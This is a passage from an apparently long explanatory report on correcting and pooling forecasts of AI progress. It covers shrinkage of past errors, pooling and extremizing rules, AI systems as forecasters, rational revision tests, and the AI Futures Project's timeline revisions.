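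METR's November 2026 report bears more directly on human-level AI because it estimates how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revisions went in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance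 of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

On balance, a benchmark correction should move the date of human-level AI only through the growth rate, and only after shrinkage. The uncertainty about what human-level AI requires should stay as wide as before. The first test of whether benchmark corrections carry over to forecasts of human-level AI will come in 2030, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament settles a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If they had raised those forecasts by 1 in log odds because of their misses on benchmarks, they would have given about 3% and 21%.

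### Corrections for one, three and ten independent errors

With n independent errors, the shrinkage weight is n/(n + k), where k is the variance of a single error divided by τ². The single-error variance estimated from the invented record is 0.38 if the errors are independent and 0.76 if their correlation is 0.5, so k is about 1.5 or 3 when τ = 0.5.

| Independent errors | Share of the average error to apply |
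|---|---|
| 1 | 25–40% |
| 3 | 50–66% |
| 10 | 77–87% |

After one independent error, the forecaster should correct for at most about two-fifths of it, widen the range and barely change forecasts on other subjects. The share should be smaller if the outcome is uncertain. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings from measurement alone, which would limit the weight on that one result to at most 22%. After seeing that result, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts already felt much too conservative, but the low growth rate behind them was a better reason to revise them than this single measurement.

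A second miss in the same direction adds weight if it has a different cause. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes such an update. Its author was surprised by how good Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were, but didn't change his mind much, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He updated more when Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. If the two surprises were independent, the weight would rise from 40% to 57%. Successive models from the same companies share methods and computing power, so the real increase is probably smaller.

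With three independent errors, a forecaster can reasonably apply half to two-thirds of the average, and partial pooling starts to be useful if the errors cover more than one subject. With ten, the choice of spread hardly matters. The forecaster can then apply about four-fifths of the average and start checking whether the error depends on the length of the forecast.

A forecaster who asks one long-range question a year would need a decade to collect ten independent errors. The easiest way to collect them sooner is to ask questions that settle within a few months and whose errors have different causes. Twelve benchmark questions that settle together, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, count as fewer than two independent errors. Spreading twelve questions across four unrelated groups of three, with the same correlation inside each group, raises the count to six. The groups might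 cover benchmark scores, company revenue, data centre construction and the share of workers who use AI, with different groups settling in different quarters.

Splitting one long question into several short ones helps less. If a forecaster's growth rate is too low by 0.8 doublings a year, a three-month forecast will be too low by only 0.2 doublings, which noise can easily hide. When growth varies randomly from quarter to quarter, four consecutive three-month forecasts provide roughly as much information about the growth rate as a single one-year forecast. The short forecasts are more useful for detecting a wrong starting figure.

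Some short-range questions could also test the transfer to human-level AI. For example, a forecaster could predict the next leading model's time horizon as measured by automatic tests and as judged by software maintainers. After several models, the forecaster could see whether the gap between the two is growing.

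## Combining several forecasts that may share a bias

Independent errors take years to collect, so many forecasters turn to other people's forecasts instead. Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy because errors that differ between forecasters partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce an error that all of them make.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n forecasters predict the same quantity. Each has a bias b and an error variance σ², and r is now the correlation between different people's errors on that one question. The expected squared error of their average is

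b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

In the invented record, measured in doublings, the bias is 0.8, the variance is 0.76 and the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.5. One forecaster has an expected squared error of 1.40. Averaging three forecasters lowers it to 1.15, and averaging ten lowers it to 1.06. However many forecasts are averaged, the error stays above 1.02, of which 0.64 comes from the shared bias and 0.38 from shared surprise. A single forecaster who removed half the bias would have an error of 0.92, which is lower than any number of forecasters could reach by averaging without reducing the bias.

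If forecasters have different biases, the average of their forecasts has the average of their biases. If one forecaster is typically 0.8 doublings too low and another is typically 0.4 too high, their average forecast is typically 0.2 too low.

A second formula holds for any single question. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take it from work by Krogh and Vedelsby in the 1990s:

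squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose three forecasters give an event 10%, 20% and 40%, which averages 23%. If the event happens, their squared errors average 0.603, while the squared error of the average forecast is 0.588. If it doesn't happen, those figures are 0.070 and 0.054. The gap is about 0.016 in both cases because it equals the variance of the three forecasts, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecast therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, though it can be worse than the best of them. If all three forecasters give the same wrong forecast, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

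### Pooling rules

Pooling means combining several forecasts into one by a stated formula. The table applies the common rules to the forecasts of 10%, 20% and 40%, then again with the first forecast changed from 10% to 0.1%. The odds o are p/(1 − p).

| Rule | Formula | 10%, 20%, 40% | 0.1%, 20%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 23% | 20% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 20% | 20% |
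| Trimmed mean | mean after dropping equal numbers from each end | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), then O/(1 + O) | 21% | 5% |
| Same, extremized | Oᵃ/(1 + Oᵃ), here with a = 1.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| Same, shifted for a shared bias | add s to the log odds of the pool, here s = 1 | 42% | 13% |

The first four rules give similar results when the forecasts are moderate. They differ a lot when one forecaster is nearly certain, because the geometric mean of odds gives extreme probabilities much more influence, and a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. The median limits the influence of extreme forecasts, which helps when some of them are typing errors or jokes but loses information when an outlying forecaster knows something the others don't.

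The last two rows use the same three forecasts but give results 30 points apart, because extremizing assumes the forecasters are too timid and the shift assumes they all err in the same direction. The choice among the first four rules matters much less.

### Weights from past accuracy

It seems wasteful to give a good forecaster and a poor one the same weight. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), and showed on airline passenger figures that a combination could beat both of its parts. If the typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂ and their correlation is ρ, the first forecast should get the weight

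(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets the rest. The formula is right if the three inputs are right, but forecasters have to estimate them. Suppose two people are equally good and their errors are independent, so each should get half the weight. With six past errors each, there is a 10% chance that luck will give one of them at least 81%, and the combined squared error will then be at least 38% larger than with equal weights. With only two errors each, the 10% chance is of a weight of 95% or more.

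Correlated errors make the problem worse because they can produce negative weights. If one forecaster's typical error is 20% larger than the other's and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the weaker forecaster a weight of −0.29, which puts the combined forecast outside the range of the two individual forecasts. Clemen and Winkler used weights like this and got a combined GNP forecast of −9.0% when every model had predicted growth.

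Economists have often found that simple averages of forecasts do as well as or better than more complex combinations, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Stock and Watson (2004) used the phrase in a study that found this pattern for output growth in seven countries. Smith and Wallis (2009) traced the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights, which can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

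Giving some forecasters more weight than others has worked when they have long track records. In the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical tournament, averages that favoured people who had been accurate and who frequently updated their forecasts did better than plain averages, but the organisers had scored those people on many questions with mostly unrelated causes.

Roger Cooke's method, from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is a careful way to get weights from few questions. The analyst asks each expert for ranges on perhaps ten quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. An expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by an information score. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.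 In checks on dozens of past studies, these weights mostly did better than equal ones, though the analysts usually had to test them on more questions of the same kind rather than on the quantity they wanted to forecast.

In principle, LEAP's settled questions could serve as the test questions for AI, but Cooke's calibration score treats test questions as independent. If one surprisingly capable model settles eight of ten questions, the method will give nearly all the weight to whoever was most bullish at the time, whether or not their reasoning was sound. Weights based on the first AI results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would have heavily favoured domain experts over superforecasters. By spring 2026 the superforecasters had caught up, so weights from 2022 might now favour the wrong group.

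Equal weights are the sensible default for combining AI forecasts. The exception is a forecaster with a known fault, such as an outdated starting figure, and even then fixing the fault is better than lowering the weight.

### Why extremizing makes a shared bias worse

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for it in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Random error near 0% or 100% mostly pushes forecasts inwards, so an average of noisy forecasts is too close to the middle. Each forecaster is also sensibly cautious because they know they have only part of the evidence, but the group has more of it.

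How far to extremize a combined forecast depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. For example, three people might start from even odds and each find a different, unrelated piece of evidence that moves them to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 1 to 64, about 1.5%. That is the same as extremizing the 1 to 4 odds with an exponent of 3. If all three people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 20%, and the exponent should be 1.

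The exponent depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) fitted it to forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events, and their extremized pool beat several standard rules for combining forecasts. People forecasting AI mostly look at the same benchmark charts and company announcements, which is a reason to keep the exponent close to 1.

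A shared bias is a stronger reason for caution about extremizing. Suppose all three forecasters are too low by 1 in log odds, so the right pooled probability is 42% instead of 21%. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 multiplies the pooled log odds, including the bias, by 1.5. This lowers the pooled probability to 12% and increases its distance from the right answer from 1 to 1.66 in log odds. The avoidable part of the expected Brier score doubles, from 0.044 to 0.089.

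Extremizing would have made AI forecasts from 2022 less accurate. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the result that occurred on the MATH benchmark, and domain experts gave it 21.4%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 turns those into 3% and 12%. Both groups gave probabilities below 50% to all four AI outcomes, so extremizing would have lowered all eight probabilities, even though all four outcomes occurred.

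The order matters when a forecaster both shifts and extremizes a pool. Shifting the invented pool by +1 and then extremizing gives 38%. Extremizing first and then shifting by +1 gives 27%, because extremizing increases the bias to 1.5 and the shift removes only two-thirds of it. The size of the shift should come from past errors of the same kind of forecast it will be applied to, whether raw or extremized pools.

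### Correcting each forecast or the pool

If all the forecasts share the same bias in log odds, correcting it before or after combining them with a median or a geometric mean of odds gives the same result. With an ordinary mean, the order makes a small difference. For example, adding 1 to the log odds of forecasts of 10%, 20% and 40% gives 23%, 40% and 64%, which average 43%. Averaging the original forecasts first gives 23%, and adding 1 to the log odds of that average gives 45%.

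The order of correcting and combining matters when the forecasters' biases differ. If the forecaster who said 40% has already allowed for past misses, only the other two forecasts need the shift, and the geometric mean of odds is 34% instead of 42%. Correcting each forecast separately is better in that case, but each correction relies on one person's short record.

A reasonable compromise is to fix known faults in the individual forecasts first, pool the results with equal weights, and then apply a single correction, shrunk toward zero, based on the pool's own past errors. That correction applies only while the pool stays roughly the same. If half the members have left or changed their methods, the past errors are no longer a reliable guide to the pool's bias.

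Weather services face the same problem and have largely solved it. They run several computer models, or one model from several starting points, and the resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, tends to have a bias and too narrow a spread. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the m raw forecasts x₁ to xₘ with a single normal distribution:

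mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ

variance = c + d × (variance among the members)

The constant a removes shared bias, the b's weight the members, and c and d set the width. The constant c keeps the range from becoming too narrow when all the members agree because they share a fault. The test used 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, produced by running one weather model with five sets of starting conditions. Gneiting and colleagues refitted the formula on a sliding 40-day window. For air pressure, the typical error was 9% smaller than for an ensemble with only its bias removed.

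That formula has eight numbers to estimate. Forty days of data are enough because many weather stations report every day and the weather changes from week to week, which gives enough independent errors. AI forecasters have far fewer independent errors, and the members of their panels change. They can estimate a if they shrink it heavily, but they should fix the b's at 1/m. They have to set the width by judgment and should not rely on the spread among members alone, since members who read the same sources will agree closely whether or not they are right.

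### Three methods, one model

The AI Futures Project combines estimates from different methods as well as from different forecasters. Since August 2026, it has used three methods to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder milestone requires, which is an input to its model. The first extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length a forecaster thinks the milestone needs. The second extrapolates coding uplift. The third fits a curve between the leading AI developer's revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and each forecaster guesses what revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone.

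The model runs once for each method, and each author chooses weights for combining the three results. Uplift gets the most weight because the milestone is easier to match to a level of uplift than to a level of revenue or a time horizon. The authors acknowledge that time horizons are easier to measure.

Kokotajlo wrote that his three answers had agreed "independently", and the agreement made him slightly more confident. They are far from independent:

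- All three run through one model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power and staff. Halstead notes that those input series hadn't been updated since the previous December, and that he now expected more investment than they showed.
- Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift is five months partly because he defers to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The Anthropic survey figures behind it imply about three and a half.
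- Uplift relies on surveys of Anthropic's employees, and the revenue estimate leans on Anthropic's growth.

METR's November report suggested that all three had been too slow. Asking well-informed outsiders would not have helped much. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. One higher estimate came from Anthropic itself, which put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the report.

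Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher with a new set of methods.

| Method | Date | What it extends or uses |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 | the recent pace of progress |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | self-reported speed-ups |
| Automation of research tasks | late 2027 | a graph published by Anthropic |
| Software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI, and in one version the self-reports |
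| Tom Davidson's simplified model | 2027 | an assumed feedback loop in software alone |
| August model, keeping only matching runs | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

Most of the right-hand column is based on one METR report and on what Anthropic has published about itself, so a mistake in METR's estimate would move several of the dates at once. If the methods' errors have an average correlation of 0.7, together they count as about 1.3 independent methods.

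In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. He compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. He finds that time horizons are much shorter on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This doesn't refute METR, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. But a pool that included an estimate based on his data would have a wider range, and reflect the uncertainty better, than six estimates that start from Anthropic.

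### Pooling the authors' own dates

The group's three authors also disagree with one another. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how to pool whole distributions.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
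| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One way to combine the forecasts is to average the dates in each column, which gives a median of December 2028. The other is to pick a date and average the probabilities. Kokotajlo gives a little under 90% by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Lifland 50%, for an average of about two-thirds.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities is safer than averaging their dates. If one forecaster is nearly sure of 2028 and another is nearly sure of 2032, averaging their dates gives a confident forecast of 2030, which neither believes. Averaging their probabilities gives peaks at 2028 and 2032, and the wide range reflects their disagreement.

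A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging even as the predicted dates drew near, and one of the authors agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views with no pressure to conform. The second reader's approach is better for pooling because members who talk each other into agreement make their errors more correlated, although sharing facts and correcting mistakes is still worthwhile. By November, the METR report had moved all the authors' forecasts for the superhuman researcher to 2027, and the pool lost much of its variety in a single week.

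### Expert and superforecaster medians

LEAP reports separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. The experts and superforecasters gave almost identical forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026, but both groups had started from the same baseline and could see the same public trend, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than readers tend to assume. If the horizon reaches the 6 hours that Todd forecast, each group will have missed by about 0.8 doublings, and so will a pool of their forecasts.

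Medians also don't show how much a panel's members disagree. A median of 60% could come from a panel whose members all said 60% or from one with forecasts ranging from 30% to 80%, and the second panel's members probably have more separate information. Quartiles show this spread, so it is better to use them as well when pooling LEAP's groups.

### AI systems as forecasters

A panel can now include AI systems. The Hindustan Times reported that on September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's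 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. That forecast was 85 points too low. It is only one question, but it adds to the cases in which forecasters expected too little of AI.

The cup's questions settle within about four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a stronger human comparison. In July the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best models had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so AI systems are being compared with a fixed past result. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer.

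Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a problem that matters more for pooling. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and a pool of systems that all start from the same price is mostly that price. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had beaten it by more than luck would explain after so many tests.

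In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, but that comparison is unreliable because every forecaster's error on a yes-or-no question contains the same outcome, which makes errors correlated even between people who have nothing in common. If 40% of events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random around 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common fault. The models were also old and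 saw only the question and its background, with no news search. They may have seen some of the answers in training, though the correlation was still 0.78 after the suspicious questions were dropped.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. The three top-ranked models are therefore likely to make more similar errors than three models chosen at random.

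Close agreement between AI forecasters is hard to interpret because they may share a bias. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040 and got probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. All three may be right, but they may also have reasoned from the same base rates and articles.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI systems underestimate AI progress as people have. There is reason to expect that they do, because they learn from text written when AI was weaker. A tendency to answer "yes" would push the other way on questions like "Will an AI reach this score by December?" and might cancel part of the human bias, but this effect is unreliable because the next model may lean differently.

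Mixing people and AI systems also adds less variety than it used to, because human forecasters now use AI for research. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system as another professional forecaster. Spiro tested whether the Metaculus community moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT appeared and found no shift beyond what the facts explained. However, the test covered early 2023 and had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

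One advantage of AI systems is that their makers can rerun them on old questions, giving them only information from before the outcome. This can produce hundreds of scored forecasts in a day, which could make up for AI's short records. Weather services also rerun their models on past dates when they upgrade them. The method works only if the system hasn't already learned the outcomes in training, and 27% of Spiro's questions showed signs that it had. Even a thousand reruns over 2025 still cover only one year of AI progress.

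### Choosing members for different errors

A new forecaster can be worse than the current one and still improve a simple average of the two. If both are unbiased, how much worse it can be depends on the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation with the current forecaster | The new forecaster's typical error can be up to |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% larger |
| 0.5 | 30% larger |
| 0.9 | 5% larger |

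Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic tested this trade-off with five AI forecasters on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had specially trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest to replace. The best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, since each could replace the other.

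The best team was picked using the same questions it was scored on, and no confidence intervals are given, so Grok 4's margin is probably overstated. The general pattern is more credible than the choice of team because it follows from the formulas.

Combining models improves accuracy less when their errors are related. The main American hub for COVID-19 forecasts combined 28 models, but they fell into a few families, with correlations often above 0.95 within a family and weak or negative ones between families. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that the combined forecast improved accuracy by 34%, and calculates that 28 unbiased models with unrelated errors would have improved it by 97%. By the formula for averages, that 97% should be 81%, because the typical error falls with the square root of the number of models. The actual improvement was far below either figure.

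There are too few errors in AI forecasts to group forecasters into families by error, so they have to be grouped by their inputs. Before pooling, it helps to write down the data each forecast starts from, the growth rate it assumes, whose judgment it defers to, and which company it describes. Forecasts that match on most of these belong to one family. Pooling within each family first, then giving the families equal weight, keeps ten people extending METR's trend from outvoting one person working from company usage data.

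Suppose four forecasters extend the time-horizon trend and put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2028 at 60%, 65%, 70% and 65%. A fifth, who works from data on what companies actually delegate to AI, puts it at 25%. A plain average of all five is 57%. Averaging the four first, then averaging that result with the fifth forecast, gives 45%. The 45% figure is better if the four share an assumption that could be wrong, and the list of inputs should show whether they do. It isn't always better, because the fifth forecaster may just be bad at forecasting.

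Variety does not justify adding a forecaster who knows nothing. Someone who says 90% to everything increases the disagreement in the pool, but raises the average member's error by more. If a panel is known to be optimistic, shifting its forecast corrects the bias more precisely than recruiting a pessimist, and the panel can drop the shift when the bias goes away.

Collecting forecasts before any discussion preserves whatever separate information the group's members have, and a second round afterwards can correct misreadings. The forecasts should also date from the same time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and warns that they were made on different days. If one forecast predates a major model release and another follows it, part of the gap between them comes from the release rather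 than disagreement, and averaging them gives half the weight to an outdated forecast.

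## How fast and how often to revise

When something important happens, every forecast in a pool goes out of date, and its author has to decide how far and how soon to revise it. One firm rule from probability theory is that rational forecasters, who keep their probabilities consistent and take full account of new evidence, can't predict the direction of their own next change.

### Why the next change should be unpredictable

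Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p today and will see one of several possible pieces of news before the next review ("nothing much happened" counts as news). Piece i has a chance qᵢ of being the one they see, and after seeing it they would give the event the probability pᵢ. Then qᵢpᵢ is the chance that they see piece i and the event also happens. Adding these up over all the pieces gives the whole chance of the event:

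p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

The right-hand side is also the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold at the next review. Today's probability equals that average, so the expected change is zero.

For example, a forecaster at 20% might be waiting for a benchmark result. They see a one in four chance of a high score, which would move them to 35%. A low score would move them to 15%. The average is 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20, so these plans are consistent with their current forecast. If they planned to stay at 20% after a low score, the average would be almost 24%, and they would be expecting their own forecast to rise.

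The rule covers only what the forecaster knows, so someone better informed may easily predict which way the forecaster will move. It also doesn't require as many upward revisions as downward ones. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in each month, or 21.5% over a year. Each quiet month lowers the forecast, at first by 1.6 points, while the event would raise it to 100%. A perfectly rational forecaster will lower this forecast twelve times in a row 78% of the time.

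### Two tests for a record of revisions

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus tested whether forecast revisions are unpredictable, as they should be. If they are, each revision is uncorrelated with the one before it. A positive correlation means that forecasters take in news too slowly, and a negative one means that they overshoot and then go back. Nordhaus found that successive revisions to economic and energy forecasts tended to go in the same direction.

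A forecaster can run this test by fitting a line, across many forecasts, that predicts each change from the previous one. If the slope is 0.4, a rise of 5 points tends to be followed by another 2 points at the next review, then 0.8 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − 0.4) = 8.3 points. The forecaster would do better to make most of that move at once. With a short record, they should shrink the slope towards zero before using it.

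Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecast moves with how much it settles. They measure movement by the squared change in probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Write p′ for the next probability and E for the average over what might happen. Because E[p′] = p,

- expected movement is E[(p′ − p)²] = E[p′²] − p²;
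- the expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = E[p′²] − p².

A forecast's movement and the fall in its uncertainty should be equal on average at every revision, so their totals should be too. Total movement above the total fall in uncertainty suggests that the forecaster overreacts, and movement below it suggests that they react too slowly.

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty p(1 − p) |
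|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.160 |
| 30% | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| 42% | 0.014 | 0.244 |
| 55% | 0.017 | 0.248 |
| 70% | 0.023 | 0.210 |
| 100% | 0.090 | 0 |

The total movement is 0.154 and uncertainty fell by 0.160, so the test shows almost nothing wrong, even though every revision went the same way. The forecaster may have been slow to update, or the news may have arrived gradually.

A single path is weak evidence because movement varies widely between paths. If a rational forecaster stays at 20% until the event is settled, the movement is 0.64 when it happens and 0.04 when it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these average 0.16, as they should, but their standard deviation is 0.24. Even the average of a hundred such forecasts would typically be off by about 0.024. The test can therefore detect a strong tendency to react too slowly or too much, but not a mild one.

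Comparing a forecast's movement with its change in uncertainty can mislead while the question is still open. When the invented forecast reached 70%, its movement was 0.064 and its uncertainty had risen by 0.05. That looks like overreaction, although an observer would have suspected underreaction. Any forecast that starts low and climbs towards the middle, as many forecasts about advanced AI did in 2026, will look this way until the question closes.

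Large revisions are also less suspicious than they seem. A well-calibrated forecast that starts at 20% can rise to 70% in up to 29% of cases. If it did so more often, and the event happened in 70% of those cases, the event would happen more than 20% of the time overall, so the first forecast would have been too low.

### Why median dates drift later

People usually revise AI forecasts by announcing a new median date, but the rule doesn't apply to medians. The median date for a milestone moves later as time passes without it, even if nothing surprising has happened.

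A forecaster's median can move later every year without the forecaster changing their mind. For example, an invented milestone might have a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 43% spread at 5% a year from 2031. The median is in 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the median of the remaining 80% is in 2031. It moves to 2033 if 2028 also passes without it, and to 2034 if 2029 does too.

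The probability of arrival by a fixed date does follow the rule. This forecaster starts with a 57% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, including a 20% chance of arrival in 2027. The probability rises to 100% if the milestone arrives in 2027 and falls to 37/80, or 46%, if it doesn't. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 46, which rounds to 57%.

So before calling a later median a change of mind, the forecaster should roll the old forecast forward. If F(t) was the old probability of arrival by date t, the probability after waiting until today without an arrival is

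(F(t) − F(today)) / (1 − F(today))

Only the difference between the new forecast and this figure comes from new evidence or new reasoning.

The size of the drift depends on how widely the forecast is spread. In August 2026 Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2029. If it hasn't arrived by January 2027, the new median is the date by which he originally gave it a 55% chance. He spread 40 points over the two years before January 2029, and at that rate the next five would take three months. But he spread the 40 points after January 2029 over 21 years, so the drift is probably longer than three months.

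Drift also explains why the earliest date a forecaster gave usually looks wrong. As Zvi points out, events arrive later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time, but they usually arrive later than the earliest median that forecaster ever gave. Critics who remember only that date will conclude that the forecaster was too early.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions to August 2026

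The AI Futures Project is a useful case because it has published its forecast revisions and the reasons for them. It has changed which milestone it forecasts, so only dates for the same milestone can be compared directly.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| End of 2025 | AGI | December 2030 | 2035 |
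| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2, 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 16, 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | by the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, sets its decisive events in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the scenario as about an 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo said his main reason for moving his median was an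 argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between high benchmark scores and automating real work.

Lifland's 2031 forecast was later than those of the group's models, which gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, because he allowed for factors the models might have missed. He moved to 2033 in July 2025, after critics found errors in the model and evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. Early results from a replacement model led him to move his forecast to 2035 in November.

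AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model at the end of December. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it assumes less early help from AI. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Kokotajlo gives a simpler explanation, that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

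Three months later the group reversed direction. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons in April:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements with a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.
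- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.
- Some researchers at AI companies, whom the group respects, kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. The authors gave this a little weight.

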